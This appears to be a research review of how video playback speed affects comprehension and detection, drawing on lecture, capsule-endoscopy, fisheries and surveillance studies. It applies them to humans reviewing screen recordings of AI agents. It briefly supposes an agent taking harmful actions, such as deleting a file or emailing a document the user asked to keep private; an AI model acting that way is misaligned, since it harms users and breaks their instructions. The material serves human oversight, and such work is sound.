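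Small increases in speed may affect viewers' comfort more than their comprehension. In *Balancing speed and experience*, Yueh, Lim and colleagues (2025) showed people a cooking tutorial at 1x, 1.25x or 1.5x, and showed two other groups an explanation of an economic index at 1x or 1.25x. Quiz scores for the economics video did not reliably differ between speeds. In the group with an average age of 48, people averaged 2.98 correct answers out of five at 1x and 2.71 at 1.25x, a difference that could be chance. However, viewers of the cooking video rated its distortion at 2.9 on a five-point scale at 1.5x, compared with 1.9 at 1x, and were less satisfied with the faster version. Yueh and colleagues discarded more than half of the participants in two of the three experiments for careless or incomplete answers, so the results describe people who were paying attention.

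The choice between 1.5x and 2x needs more thought than the choice between 1x and 1.5x. Going from 1x to 1.5x saves 20 minutes per hour of recording, usually with little downside. Going from 1.5x to 2x saves only 10 more minutes and pushes most narration above 275 words per minute.

### Age, memory and wandering attention

Most participants in these experiments were students in their late teens or twenties. In *The effect of video playback speed on learning and mind-wandering*, Murphy, Hoover and Castel (2023) compared younger adults with people in their sixties or older. In the first of three experiments, 326 people watched the real estate lecture at 0.75x, 1x or 2x. Speed made no significant difference to the younger group, all students, but the older group did worse as speed increased.

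The second experiment tested whether faster playback keeps people's minds from wandering. The video stopped every minute so viewers could report whether they were paying attention. Younger viewers were distracted or daydreaming 42% of the time and older viewers 19% of the time. Both groups' minds wandered less at higher speeds, but wandering also became more common as the video went on, so the shorter running time may account for some of the benefit. This time speed did not significantly affect either group's test scores.

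The benefit did not appear in the third experiment, which used the Roman Empire lecture at 1x and 2x with new participants recruited online. At each speed, some viewers answered seven questions about their attention, and the rest watched without interruption. Viewers who answered the questions were mind-wandering 24% of the time at 1x and 29% at 2x, a difference that could be due to chance. Older viewers scored roughly 14 points lower at 2x, judging by the reported coefficients.

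Younger viewers who watched without interruption also did significantly worse at 2x, by about 8 points. This condition is the most like ordinary viewing, and these viewers were not drawn from a university's student pool. Younger viewers who answered questions along the way did about equally well at both speeds. Perhaps the interruptions gave them a moment to catch up or reminded them to concentrate. If so, pausing every few minutes might make 2x safer. But the questions did not protect older viewers, and the pattern should be confirmed before anyone relies on it.

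Across all three experiments, older adults showed an overall loss at higher speeds, but younger adults did not. People whose minds wandered more scored lower, but faster playback reduced wandering only in the second experiment, so relying on speed to keep a reviewer alert would be unwise.

Working memory capacity matters as well as age. Chung (2026), in *When fast becomes too fast*, recorded the eye movements of 38 people aged 19 to 26 while they watched informative videos at different speeds. Those with a larger capacity remembered about as much at high speed as at normal speed, apparently by working harder, while those with a smaller capacity remembered significantly less. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that the difficulty at high speed lies in holding on to earlier sentences. A speed that suits one reviewer may therefore be too fast for a colleague of the same age.

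Taking notes adds to the load. *The effects of lecture speed and note‐taking on memory for educational material* raises the concern that students who write while an accelerated lecture plays will miss important information. At 2x, a reviewer who spends ten seconds writing a note misses part of the next 20 seconds of the recording, or about 50 words from a typical narrator. Pausing the video avoids this but gives up some of the time saved.

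### When the picture matters as well as the voice

The lecture experiments provide very little evidence about what people can see at higher speeds. Murphy and colleagues asked 80 questions, 79 of which could in principle be answered from the audio alone. For 51 of those, the answer was only spoken, and for the other 28 it was both spoken and visible. The answer to the one remaining question appeared only on the screen.

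The visible material was also easy to see. It consisted of slides beside a video of the lecturer, and a slide that stays up for a minute at 1x is still there for 30 seconds at 2x. Murphy and colleagues caution that the result may not extend to information that appears briefly or moves. A two-second warning in a screen recording is that kind of information. The narrator would have to read it aloud for the lecture studies to be a fair guide to whether the reviewer will take it in.

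Pictures can help viewers follow fast speech. Chen and colleagues compared audio alone with audio accompanied by slides or images of the instructor and found that the visuals could help, especially at higher speeds. Text helped slightly more than pictures at every speed. The usual explanation for why visuals help is that people process speech and images partly in separate channels, so a slide can supply a word that the listener missed.

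Subtitles might do the same, but the evidence is limited. In the comparisons by Huang and colleagues, faster playback had almost no effect on retention for videos with subtitles (−0.02) and a slightly larger negative effect for videos without them (−0.18). These averages rest on only six and four comparisons, respectively, and neither differs significantly from zero. In the same analysis, the loss was much larger when the teacher appeared on screen (−1.00) than when the teacher did not (−0.34), which fits poorly with the finding by Chen and colleagues that images of the instructor can help. Neither result is a sound basis for choosing a speed, because the videos in such small groups differ in many other ways.

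Slides and speech usually carry the same message, but in television news a caption may give a name or place the viewer needs while the reporter is talking about something else. In *Effects of Playback Speed on Eye Movement Behavior During News Viewing*, Gurdián-Franceschi, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez (2026) tracked the eyes of 146 people as they watched six Spanish news clips, lasting 11 to 98 seconds each, at 1x or 2x speed. Afterwards, viewers answered one factual question about each clip, often with a single word.

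Viewers at 1x got an average of 2.73 answers right out of six, and those at 2x got 2.05, a quarter fewer. The 2x group spent a larger share of its viewing time looking at the area with the captions, 19.4% compared with 14.3%. But its clips lasted half as long, so it spent less total time on the captions. For news that runs 100 seconds at 1x, the 1x group would look at them for about 14 seconds and the 2x group for just under 10. Viewers at 2x seem to have tried to make up for the faster speech by reading more, without fully succeeding. They also had less time to look at the rest of the picture.

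News is probably closer to a narrated screen recording than a lecture is, because it packs many names and facts into a short time and rarely repeats them. The test was also harder than a multiple-choice quiz, since viewers had to produce the answers themselves. But the researchers gave everyone tested on the same day the same speed, so other differences between days could have affected the results. They also excluded 21 people from the 1x group and only 5 from the 2x group, mostly because of problems with eye tracking. The 2x group was older, with an average age of 37 instead of 31, although adjusting for age did not change the main results. The loss in memory is consistent with the lecture studies, but these weaknesses make its exact size unreliable.

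For a recording in which the narrator and the screen provide different information, 1.5x is therefore the highest speed that is easy to defend on current evidence, though that evidence comes mostly from videos where listening was enough. Reading what an agent types or receives while someone else is talking is harder than any task in these experiments.

### Watching twice at 2x

Watching a recording twice at 2x takes as long as watching it once at 1x. If repetition helps memory, two fast viewings might be the better use of the time.

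Murphy and colleagues tested this with 106 students, using the same two lectures. Half watched each lecture once at 1x, and half watched it twice in a row at 2x. The groups scored 64% and 63%, respectively, so watching twice at 2x had no advantage over watching once at 1x, but a reviewer who prefers it loses nothing in comprehension.

In a second experiment, 110 students watched the lectures at 1x or 2x and took the test at least a week later. Those who started at 2x watched again at 2x immediately before the test and scored 63%, compared with 55% for students who watched only once, at 1x. In the main experiment, students who watched once at 2x and took the test straight away scored 62%, so the earlier viewing in the second experiment seems to have added almost nothing.

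Someone who has to report on a recording a week after first reviewing it will probably do better to watch it twice at increased speed, the second time before writing the report, than to watch it once at normal speed and rely on memory. Good notes might work just as well, but the experiment did not allow them.

Murphy and colleagues also tested whether order matters when students watch lectures twice, once at 1x and once at 2x. When the two viewings were back to back, students who started at 1x scored 65% and those who started at 2x scored 60%. With about a week between viewings, the scores were 64% and 62%. Neither difference was significant. These students spent 50% more time on the lectures than people who watched once at 1x, but on the immediate test they did no better than the earlier 1x groups, who had scored 64% and 65%.

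In an experiment that Huang and colleagues attribute to Ma Anran, students who watched a lesson about the water cycle at 1.5x or 2x at first remembered less than those who watched at 1x. When all students spent the same total time on the video, 1.5x no longer reduced how much they remembered, and 2x worked better than 1.5x. Together with the Los Angeles experiments, this suggests that much of the loss at 2x comes from having less time with the material, and that viewers can recover it by using the saved time to watch again.

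None of these students knew there would be a second viewing, so they could not use the first to decide what to look for in the second. A reviewer who plans a second viewing can watch at 2x, mark unclear passages and replay only those at 1x. The experiments did not test this method, but it ought to work better than replaying everything. It will not recover a remark the reviewer failed to notice the first time.

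### How well viewers judge their own comprehension

Reviewers tend to choose a speed by feel, raising it until they can no longer follow. This works only if they can tell how much they are missing.

Murphy and colleagues asked the students in the main experiment to predict their scores after each lecture, before they took the test.

| Playback speed | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
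| 1x | 54% | 65% |
| 1.5x | 49% | 60% |
| 2x | 48% | 62% |
| 2.5x | 43% | 55% |

Students at every speed scored 11 to 14 points higher than they expected, probably because they forgot to allow for correct guesses. But their predictions fell as speed rose, and only the 2.5x group expected to do significantly worse than the 1x group, which matches the test results. So immediately after viewing, students had a fair sense of how much speed had lowered their scores on average.

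That sense had faded a week later, when the students predicted their test scores. The 2.5x group expected to do about as well as the others (35%, compared with 36% for the 1x group), but it scored 50% and the 1x group scored 59%. Someone who watched a recording too fast last week may no longer realize that they remember less of it than usual.

Viewers also misjudged which methods work. Those who watched twice in a row at 2x expected to score 51%, and those who watched once at 1x expected 61%, but the two groups did equally well. In the experiments that varied the order of the speeds, 76% of students thought it was better to watch at normal speed first, but the order made no significant difference.

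In the experiments by Murphy, Hoover and Castel, older viewers generally expected to score lower at higher speeds, and they did. Younger viewers expected speed to make no difference, which was correct overall. But in the third experiment, younger viewers who watched without interruption did score lower at higher speeds. Because they did not expect this, they would have seen no reason to slow down.

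The news viewers noticed a larger change. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their comprehension 8.6 at 1x and 6.1 at 2x, according to Gurdián-Franceschi and colleagues. The viewers also rated the news's credibility 8.7 at 1x and 7.0 at 2x, even though the clips were identical. Reviewers judging whether a narrator's account is trustworthy should be wary of this effect, because a sped-up voice may make an accurate explanation sound doubtful.

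## Setting a speed for spotting brief visual events

When nobody is speaking, the safe playback speed depends mostly on how long important events stay visible. The most detailed experiments come from capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a pill-sized camera and a doctor plays back the pictures. European guidance is to keep each image on the screen for at least a tenth of a second, and doctors miss many abnormalities even at moderate speeds. Reviewers can spot larger, slower events at much faster playback speeds. For example, reviewers of fishing-boat footage counted the fish that crews kept about as well at 16x as at 4x.

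### A few images among 50,000

Doctors mostly use the capsule to find the source of bleeding that a colonoscopy did not explain, according to Health24's *Docs can miss abnormalities captured by camera-pill* (2012). The camera takes pictures as it drifts through the small intestine. *Training in Capsule Endoscopy* reports 8 to 11 hours of footage and describes software that shows one, two or four images at a time, at 5 to 40 images per second. A typical recording has 40,000 to 60,000 images, according to the gutsandgrowth blog post *Speed matters*.

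If the camera takes 50,000 images in 8 to 11 hours, it records 1.3 to 1.7 per second. A doctor who views 10 images per second is watching at roughly 6x to 8x speed, and one who views 25 per second is watching at roughly 14x to 20x. Viewing the whole recording takes 83 minutes at the slower rate and 33 minutes at the faster one.

Someone searching an agent screen recording for a single harmful action has a similar task. Nearly everything on the screen is normal, the only sign of harm may pass in an instant, and the reviewer has to choose a speed without knowing whether there is anything to find. Missed findings are often present in the footage. *Low Colon Capsule Endoscopy (CCE) False Negative Rate for Polyps*, a study of a capsule for the large intestine, attributes 20 of 26 missed polyps to the reader rather than the camera.

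### Detection at 15 to 30 images per second

In *Detection of Lesions During Capsule Endoscopy* (American Journal of Gastroenterology, 2012), Zheng, Hawkins and colleagues asked 17 doctors to read 24 clips, 18 of which contained a lesion (an area of abnormal tissue) or blood. The doctors used four common reading modes, which differed in playback speed and the number of images shown at once. The abnormality appeared in fewer than one in a thousand frames, according to gutsandgrowth.

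Exposure times depend on whether the rate counts images or screens. With four images on the screen, "20 frames per second" could mean 20 images or 20 full screens, which would be 80 images. In *PTU-229 The effect of frame rate and view mode on lesion detectability*, Nakamura, Murino and colleagues (2012) timed the same clip in several modes. It lasted 54 seconds at 10 frames per second, 34 at 15 and 20 at 25, whether the screen held one, two or four images. If the rate had counted screens, the four-image view would have taken a quarter as long as the one-image view. So the rate counts images, at least in the RAPID software they used. Zheng and colleagues probably used RAPID too, since newer versions of their software have QuickView, a RAPID feature, according to gutsandgrowth.

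At 20 images per second, a screen that shows four images at once changes five times a second, so each image stays up for 200 milliseconds. The table lists this exposure time for all four modes, along with the average exposure for a lesion that appears in five images in a row.

| Reading mode | Exposure of one image | Exposure of a five-image lesion | Abnormal clips detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image, 15 per second | 67 ms | 333 ms | 45% |
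| One image, 25 per second | 40 ms | 200 ms | 26% |
| Four images, 20 per second | 200 ms | 400 ms | 47% |
| Four images, 30 per second | 133 ms | 267 ms | 43% |

Exposure time explains these results better than the number of images per second alone. Doctors did much better at 30 images per second with four on the screen than at 25 with one. The mode with the shortest exposure had by far the lowest detection rate, which would make sense if detection falls sharply somewhere between 67 and 40 milliseconds.

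But tripling the exposure from 67 to 200 milliseconds barely improved detection. Perhaps 67 milliseconds was already enough, and doctors missed the remaining lesions for other reasons. Or the extra time may only have made up for the reader having four images to check, since the eye rests on one spot for about 200 milliseconds.

The five-image column suggests another explanation, which is how long a lesion stays on the screen. At r images per second, a lesion in n consecutive images is visible for n/r seconds if the images are shown one at a time. If they are shown four at a time, each screen stays up for 4/r seconds even if only one of its images contains the lesion, so the lesion is visible for (n + 3)/r seconds on average. Showing four at a time quadruples the exposure of a one-image lesion but hardly changes that of a 50-image lesion. For lesions in four to eight images, the four modes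 rank in the same order by exposure as by detection.

That match could be luck, because the top three modes are too close to rank. The 17 doctors made 306 readings of abnormal clips, or about 76 per mode if split evenly. A detection rate near 45% would then have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Only the drop to 26% stands out, and even that is less certain than it would be with independent readings, because each doctor and each clip contributed many of them. The detection rates also don't account for false alarms, so part of the drop may reflect greater caution about calling a clip abnormal.

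Detection depended even more on the type of abnormality than on the mode. The doctors detected 69% of angioectasias, which are small clusters of abnormal blood vessels, but 46% of masses and polyps, 38% of ulcers and erosions, and 17% of bleeding. A single detection rate for all events in a recording can obscure such large differences between types. More experienced doctors did not perform significantly better. The best reader, who had read 45 capsule recordings before the study, found 78% of the abnormalities, while the worst, who had read more than 11,000, found 17%.

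According to Health24, senior researcher Eric Goldberg concluded that doctors need to read "much more slowly". The experiment only partly supports this. Its results are good reason to avoid 25 images per second in single view, but it tested no speed below 15, and doctors missed more than half of the lesions in each of the three better modes.

Goldberg's centre has a second doctor look at the images. If each reader found 45% of lesions and their misses were unrelated, the two together would find 70%. The real gain is probably smaller, because readers tend to find the same lesions hard to spot.

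### Below 15 images per second

Nakamura and colleagues did test a slower rate. Three expert and three non-expert readers watched a clip containing 60 images of angioectasias in nine combinations of layout (one, two or four images on the screen) and speed (10, 15 or 25 images per second). The order was random, and readers could not pause. They pressed a manual counter each time they saw a positive image. The experiment appeared in a 2012 conference abstract and then in full in Digestive Diseases and Sciences in 2015.

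| Images per second | Reading time | Positive images counted, of 60 | Share counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54 s | 45 | 75% |
| 15 | 34 s | 31 | 52% |
| 25 | 20 s | 22 | 37% |

These counts are averages over the three views. Readers counted significantly more images at 10 per second than at either faster rate. They also counted more when more images were on the screen: 24 with one, 36 with two and 38 with four. The best combination was four images at 10 per second, with 51 counted, and the worst was one image at 25 per second, with 14. Each image was visible for 400 milliseconds in the best combination and 40 in the worst.

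As in the earlier study, the benefit of longer exposure leveled off. Doubling the exposure from one image to two added 12 to the count, but doubling it again to four added only 2.

However, some of the losses at higher rates may have occurred because readers could not press the counter fast enough, even when they saw the lesion. At 25 images per second, a reader has a fifth of a second to press the counter five times for a lesion that fills five consecutive images. Dividing the counts by the reading times gives 0.8 presses per second at the slowest rate, 0.9 at the middle rate and 1.1 at the fastest. Readers pressed at nearly the same pace throughout, as they might if their counting speed limited the totals.

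A doctor who counts only two of a lesion's five images has still found the lesion and can stop to examine it, so the experiment may overstate the harm of faster reading in practice. In other ways the experiment was too easy, because positive images made up about one in nine of those in the clip, the readers knew exactly what to look for, and they saw the same clip nine times. The counter totals also don't distinguish correct presses from mistaken ones.

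Together, the two experiments provide reasonable evidence for choosing 10 images per second over 25. The evidence for choosing 10 over 15 comes mainly from the second experiment, and the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### What European guidance recommends

Rondonotti, Spada and colleagues (2018) set out reading speeds for the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy in *Small-bowel capsule endoscopy and device-assisted enteroscopy for diagnosis and treatment*. They suggested a maximum of 10 images per second with one image on the screen and 20 with two or more. The recommendation was weak and the evidence was low quality, because some studies had found few missed diagnoses at any speed while others, including the two above, had found that faster reading caused misses.

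The society's current standard, *Performance measures for small-bowel endoscopy* (2025), keeps both limits and adds a target that hospitals can audit. At least 90% of recordings, and ideally 95%, should be read within the limits. This means each image stays on the screen for at least 100 milliseconds when one or two are shown at once, and at least 200 milliseconds when there are four.

Studies may disagree partly because they differ in what counts as a miss. Disease that affects a long stretch of intestine appears in many images, so a reader can overlook many of them and still make the right diagnosis. With a single small lesion, the reader may have only one chance to see it. Rondonotti and colleagues report that viewing several images at once seems to save time without missing lesions, especially when the disease is widespread. *First Brazilian expert consensus for video capsule endoscopy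 and balloon-assisted enteroscopy* (2026) adopts the same speed limits and describes the loss from faster reading as small but measurable. Similarly, someone reviewing a recording of an agent has many chances to notice a habit that the agent repeats for an hour, but may have only one chance to notice it deleting a file.

Both European documents advise particular care in the first part of the small intestine, and the 2018 review recommends a playback speed below the usual limits there. Strong muscle contractions can push the capsule through quickly, and it has to pass sharp bends, where bile and foam may also hide the intestinal wall. Suppose the camera takes 1.7 images per second. A lesion in view for six seconds appears in about ten images, which last one second when played at 10 per second. If the capsule passes it in 1.2 seconds, the lesion appears in only two images, which last a fifth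 of a second. They would have to be played at 2 per second to last a full second. By the same reasoning, a reviewer should slow down where an agent works fastest.

Slower reading also uses up more of the reader's attention. According to the 2025 standard, reading a recording often takes 40 to 60 minutes. In *The impact of reader fatigue on the accuracy of capsule endoscopy interpretation* (Shonde, Lam and colleagues, 2021), 16 experienced readers and 16 novices read six recordings in one sitting. Experienced readers' detection fell after the first recording and then stayed level, while novices' accuracy did not change. Alertness tests and fatigue ratings did not predict the decline, so feeling alert is poor evidence that a reader is still accurate.

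On average, experienced readers found 48.3% of the known lesions and novices found 21.3%. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, by contrast, non-experts did as well as experts, counting 34 positive images to the experts' 32. This is probably because Nakamura's readers had to spot only one kind of lesion, whereas Shonde's cases contained a variety. Training may matter less for seeing a red spot than for recognizing which of many unusual-looking features are signs of disease.

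### Where the comparison with screen recordings breaks down

A capsule recording is a series of still images taken more than half a second apart. The view can change completely from one image to the next, so a lesion does not stand out by appearing suddenly. On a computer desktop, most of the screen stays the same, so a new window is conspicuous. In this respect, an agent recording may be easier to review at high speed.

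Recognizing the event is often harder. A doctor can identify many lesions by colour and shape, but a reviewer may have to read a command, and 400 milliseconds, the longest exposure Nakamura and colleagues tested, is only enough time to read a word or two.

Capsule readers also have a known set of abnormalities to look for, and they can usually judge an image without remembering the previous hundred. Judging an agent's action can require remembering what happened earlier. Emailing a document may be what the user asked for, or a serious breach if the user told the agent twenty minutes earlier to keep it private. A tenth of a second per image is therefore a minimum for noticing that something is there, and is little help in estimating how long a reviewer needs to understand it. The capsule limits apply most directly to someone flicking through screenshots to find a distinctive picture, such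 as a bank's login page.

### Fishing boats at 4x, 8x and 16x

Fisheries regulators also have long recordings to review, in their case of people at work. In *Detection Accuracy in the Hawaiʻi Longline Electronic Monitoring Program*, Stahl and Carnes (2020) compared playback at 4x, 8x and 16x on video from boats that haul in long lines of baited hooks. Three reviewers, who had all worked as observers at sea, watched 240 hauls, including repeat viewings. The researchers compared the reviewers' counts with those of an observer who had been on board.

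A haul of about 2,700 hooks takes 12 hours, so a hook comes up roughly every 16 seconds. That becomes one every four seconds at 4x and one every second at 16x. The researchers used no higher speed because beyond 16x their system skipped parts of the video, so some catches would never have appeared on screen.

The ratio for each haul is the observer's count divided by the reviewer's. A ratio of 1 means the counts agree, and a higher ratio means the reviewer found fewer animals. For fish that the crew kept, the average ratio was close to 1 at every speed. For discarded animals, reviewers generally found fewer than the observer. Their average ratios at 8x ranged from 1.10 to 1.51, so the least successful reviewer counted roughly two thirds as many animals as the observer. An obvious explanation is that kept fish come aboard and stay in view while the crew handles them, whereas a discarded animal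 may be gone in moments.

Counts of discarded animals were closest to the observer's at 8x. Two reviewers did worst at 16x, and the third did about equally badly at 4x and 16x. These results don't show that 8x is better than 4x, because the hauls reviewed at 8x were different from the others. Results varied considerably by trip even at one speed, with ratios of 1.16 to 1.48 across the three trips that all the reviewers watched at 8x. Stahl and Carnes had planned to compare the same hauls at 4x and 16x, but the contractor delivered incomplete data.

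Matching totals can also hide errors. If a reviewer misses five fish and counts five others twice, the ratio is still 1. The observers may have missed some animals too, although the researchers treated their counts as correct.

The researchers deliberately included trips on which the boats had caught protected animals and did not tell the reviewers. This made the study a good test of spotting rare events. Together, the reviewers found 18 sea turtles, three marine mammals, three albatrosses and two protected sharks. They overlooked one turtle, one marine mammal and one albatross that later viewing showed were visible in the footage. Three more albatrosses never appeared on camera. Reviewers also missed five oceanic whitetip sharks, and Stahl and Carnes could not determine why because these animals appear in so little of the video. There were too few protected animals to calculate a detection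 rate for each speed.

The reviewers' method probably explains much of their success at high speed. They watched the crew as well as the water. A change in how the man at the line held his hands, or several people gathering to pull, meant an animal might be coming. Reviewers slowed down or paused once they identified a catch. Afterwards they checked a timeline of sensor readings, such as the boat's hydraulic pressure, and went back to any change with no catch marked beside it. They were also advised to review for no more than six hours a day. So the results describe 16x playback with pauses, cues and a second check, which is considerably safer than watching straight through at 16x.

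Agent recordings may contain similar cues. A password prompt often comes before an action worth reviewing closely, and a log of commands could serve as the timeline. But some harmful actions take a single click with no visible build-up, so they are more like the discarded fish than the kept ones.

Stahl and Carnes estimate that a reviewer gets through three hauls a week at normal speed and 10 at 4x, or about 3.3 times as many, so the gain is smaller than the fourfold increase in playback speed.

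### Scoring behaviour from video

Psychologists who treat problem behaviour sometimes record hours of ordinary life to find a few incidents. In *Evaluation of the accuracy, reliability, efficiency, and acceptability of fast forwarding*, Machado, Luczynski and Hood (2018) first had three groups of five observers score 10-minute recordings at three speeds. They then used 90-minute recordings to compare 3.5x playback with momentary time sampling. In this method, the observer checks whether the behaviour is happening only at fixed moments, which in this study were every 3.5 seconds.

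Researchers concluded that 3.5x is a workable speed for scoring problem behaviour. At that speed, a 90-minute recording takes about 26 minutes to review, and the observer still watches the whole recording. Time sampling, however, can miss a brief incident, as can a recording with sparse screenshots.

Practice may allow higher speeds. Behaviorist Book Club, a site that summarizes research for practitioners, describes a 2021 experiment by Machado's group in which adults took a 30-minute computer lesson in scoring behaviour at 5x, with feedback after each practice clip. Their error fell below 11%, and they still had the skill two weeks later. Review time fell by two thirds, although uninterrupted playback at 5x would cut it by four fifths. This account is second-hand, and how serious an 11% error is may depend on how often the behaviour occurred.

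Playback speed can also change how reviewers judge what they see. *The Effect of Video Playback Speed on Perception of Technical Skill* (Kelly, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research in which faster playback raised viewers' ratings of more skilled surgeons in simulated keyhole operations. A reviewer who grades an agent's competence as well as looking for incidents should therefore use the same speed for all the recordings they compare.

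## Fast-forwarding surveillance footage

People who know what they are looking for can find a walking figure in surveillance footage at 16x, and they can often get the gist of an edited film at even higher speeds. There is much less evidence on how many brief acts they miss. The main experiments on fast-forwarded video compared one fast version with another, without a 1x condition, so their results don't show what viewers lose by speeding up.

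Police have good reason to want to know how accurate reviewers are at faster playback speeds. *Identification from CCTV* (Davis, Forrest and colleagues, 2018) reports that police searched more than 200,000 hours of footage after the 2011 London riots and identified 4,000 suspects. Watching 200,000 hours once at 1x would take 100 people a year, with each working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. At 4x, it would take 25 people.

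In 2008, Hillstrom and colleagues found very little research on how well people review footage. Their report for the Home Office relied heavily on studies of similar jobs, such as luggage screening and radar monitoring, and did not discuss playback speed.

Time-lapse recordings, which store too few images to show smooth motion, provide some indirect evidence. Kurzhals cites a 2007 article by Scott-Brown and Cronin for the claim that viewers notice criminal behaviour much less well in time-lapse footage than at normal speed. Hillstrom and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment in which people watched for suspicious but non-violent behaviour. Adding a delay between frames, which broke up the motion, significantly lowered detection in black-and-white footage. The drop in colour footage was not significant, perhaps because detection was already poor. Frame skipping also breaks up motion, but the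 experiment did not test faster playback, so it gives no estimate of how much detection falls at 4x or 8x.

### Searching for a cartoon figure at 10x and 20x

Hoferlin and colleagues tested four ways of displaying fast-forwarded video on 24 people. A thesis by Kurzhals describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. The first two were frame skipping and blending. The third, object trails, keeps the current image sharp and adds ghostly copies of moving objects at their earlier positions. The fourth, predictive trajectories, adds an arrow showing where each object is expected to go. In the thesis, each object also has a bright tail showing where it has been.

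Participants watched a 15-minute recording of a car park and footpath at 20x and an 18-minute recording of a busy street at 10x. Kurzhals had added a cartoon figure modelled on Waldo, from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. It had muted colours and walked the same routes as the real people, appearing 13 times in the car park recording and 8 times in the street recording. Participants could not pause the video. They pressed a buzzer whenever they saw the figure, and a press still counted up to two seconds after it had gone. Everyone watched both recordings with all four methods, and the figure appeared at different times in each version.

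Kurzhals scored participants with a measure called F1. It combines the hit rate with precision, which is the share of buzzer presses that were correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

A perfect score of 1 requires finding every figure with no false alarms. A lower score doesn't show how many of the errors were misses and how many were false alarms. Someone who finds six of the eight figures in the street and makes one false press scores 0.8, as does someone who finds all eight and makes four false presses. Kurzhals notes that in practice a miss should count for more than a false alarm.

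The table shows which differences between methods were statistically significant. The last two columns come from a separate task, in which participants saw the methods in pairs and said which made movement easier to follow. A method got one point each time someone preferred it and half a point for a tie, up to 72 points for each recording.

| Method | Finding the figure at 20x | Finding the figure at 10x | Following movement at 20x | Following movement at 10x |
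|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame skipping | Better than blending and trajectories | Better than blending | 42.5 | 44 |
| Object trails | Better than blending and trajectories | No significant difference | 34 | 25 |
| Predictive trajectories | Worse than skipping and trails | No significant difference | 48.5 | 42.5 |
| Blending | Worse than skipping and trails | Worse than skipping | 19 | 32.5 |

The thesis reports F1 scores only in charts and gives no separate hit rates for the four methods. Its best evidence on absolute accuracy comes from a pilot test in which four people watched the car park at 16x. Their scores were mostly close to 100% with every method, so Kurzhals raised the speed to 20x and added figures in harder places, such as inside a group of people or briefly along the edge of the picture. Four people are too few for a precise estimate, but the pilot shows that 16x can be slow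 enough to find a known figure in a fairly quiet scene.

The scores at 20x are harder to interpret because random presses could count as correct. The car park recording lasts 46 seconds at that speed. (The thesis says 57 seconds, which is its length at 16x and probably left over from the pilot.) Each of the 13 figures had two seconds of extra time, 26 seconds in total, so if the appearances were spread out, a press at a random moment had about an even chance of counting as correct. In the street recording, the extra time covers only about 15% of the 107 seconds. Kurzhals acknowledges that some participants guessed during the blended video because they had learned from the other versions where the figure tended to appear. Blending was therefore probably even worse than its scores suggest.

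The experiment also does not show how much easier 10x is than 20x, because the two recordings differed in how busy they were and how often the figure appeared, and everyone watched the car park first. Kurzhals attributes the smaller differences between methods at 10x to the lower speed, but practice and the change of scene could also have contributed.

### Why frame skipping did well

At 20x, a player that skips frames shows one image for every 0.8 seconds of the recording. A person walking at an ordinary pace moves about a metre between images. The motion looks jerky, but each image is as sharp as the original, and the participants could recognize the figure by its appearance without following its movement. If the figure took 15 seconds to cross the scene, it would appear in 18 or 19 images and stay on the screen for three quarters of a second.

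With blending, each image at this speed combines 20 frames, so a walking figure becomes a faint smear. Kurzhals concludes that viewers could recognize only objects that stood still for a while, and that about 10x is the limit for sensible use of this method.

The arrows and tails gave viewers more to look at in the same short time. Some participants said the arrows drew their attention to people they might have missed. Others were so distracted by the arrows that they didn't look at the person between the arrow and the tail. When people walked close together, some people's tails covered other people. Familiarity may also have helped frame skipping, since most video players fast-forward this way.

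The evidence that frame skipping also conveys motion well is weaker because it consists of participants' preferences, and participants agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would produce. Nobody checked whether they had followed a movement correctly, and someone who finds a jerky video easy to follow may still be wrong about who handed a bag to whom.

Ordinary fast-forward is good enough for a reviewer looking for a known person or object, and blending is best avoided. Object trails were no better than frame skipping at either speed. They also need a fixed camera, because the software has to separate moving objects from a static background.

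### Previews at 32x to 256x

Researchers who build video libraries have tested much higher speeds, because their users want to learn quickly what a video is about. Wildemuth and colleagues (2003), in *How Fast Is Too Fast?*, showed 45 people previews made from every 32nd, 64th, 128th or 256th frame of a video. After each preview, participants took six tests of how well they recognized objects and actions and understood the gist.

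Speed affected four of the six measures: recognizing objects from pictures, recognizing actions, describing the gist in writing, and a visual test of gist. Gist is easier to get than detail, but it also suffers at these speeds. Kurzhals reports that the researchers recommended keeping at least one frame in 64.

That recommendation does not show that 64x is safe, because the slowest preview ran at 32x and no group watched at 1x. People at 32x could have missed half of what they would have noticed in real time, and the experiment would not have detected it. The result helps a library choose between fast previews, but a reviewer cannot use it to estimate a miss rate.

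The videos were not surveillance footage either. An edited film changes scene often, and its makers have already cut most of the uneventful time. Footage from a station concourse looks much the same for hours, and the part that matters may last a few seconds.

### One image per scene

Previews can also use key frames, which are still images chosen to represent each scene. *A Study on Video Browsing Strategies* (Ding and Marchionini, 1997) tested these on 14 people at the University of Maryland. The videos were three- to five-minute clips from educational programmes, each reduced to 23 to 25 images. Participants saw a different clip at each of five speeds, from 1 to 16 images per second.

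Before each clip, participants read a list of 20 objects, half of which appeared in the clip. Afterwards they ticked the ones they had seen. They got a point for each object they correctly ticked or left unticked, so guessing would average 10 out of 20. The playback speeds in the table are estimates that assume 24 images from a four-minute clip.

| Images per second | Approximate playback speed | Average score | Points above chance | Loss relative to 10x |
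|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10x | 16.3 | 6.3 | – |
| 4 | 40x | 14.9 | 4.9 | 22% |
| 8 | 80x | 14.4 | 4.4 | 31% |
| 12 | 120x | 12.4 | 2.4 | 61% |
| 16 | 160x | 12.8 | 2.8 | 56% |

Scores were significantly higher at 1 image per second than at any other speed. They did not differ significantly between 4 and 8 images per second, or between 12 and 16. The clearest change is therefore between 8 and 12 images per second, where the time each image is shown drops from 125 to 83 milliseconds. The European limit for capsule endoscopy, 100 milliseconds per image, is also in this range, although the tasks are very different.

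The total scores also understate how many objects people missed. Ding and Marchionini found that participants rarely ticked absent objects, even at high speeds. If someone correctly left nine of the ten absent objects unticked, a total of 12.4 would mean they recognized only three or four of the ten that were present.

Participants' understanding of the gist seemed to hold up better. When asked to choose the best of four summaries of each clip, about 60% to 70% chose correctly at every speed, with no significant differences. But this was a single question answered by 14 people at each speed, so one person's answer changed the result by 7 percentage points, and the test could easily have missed a moderate decline.

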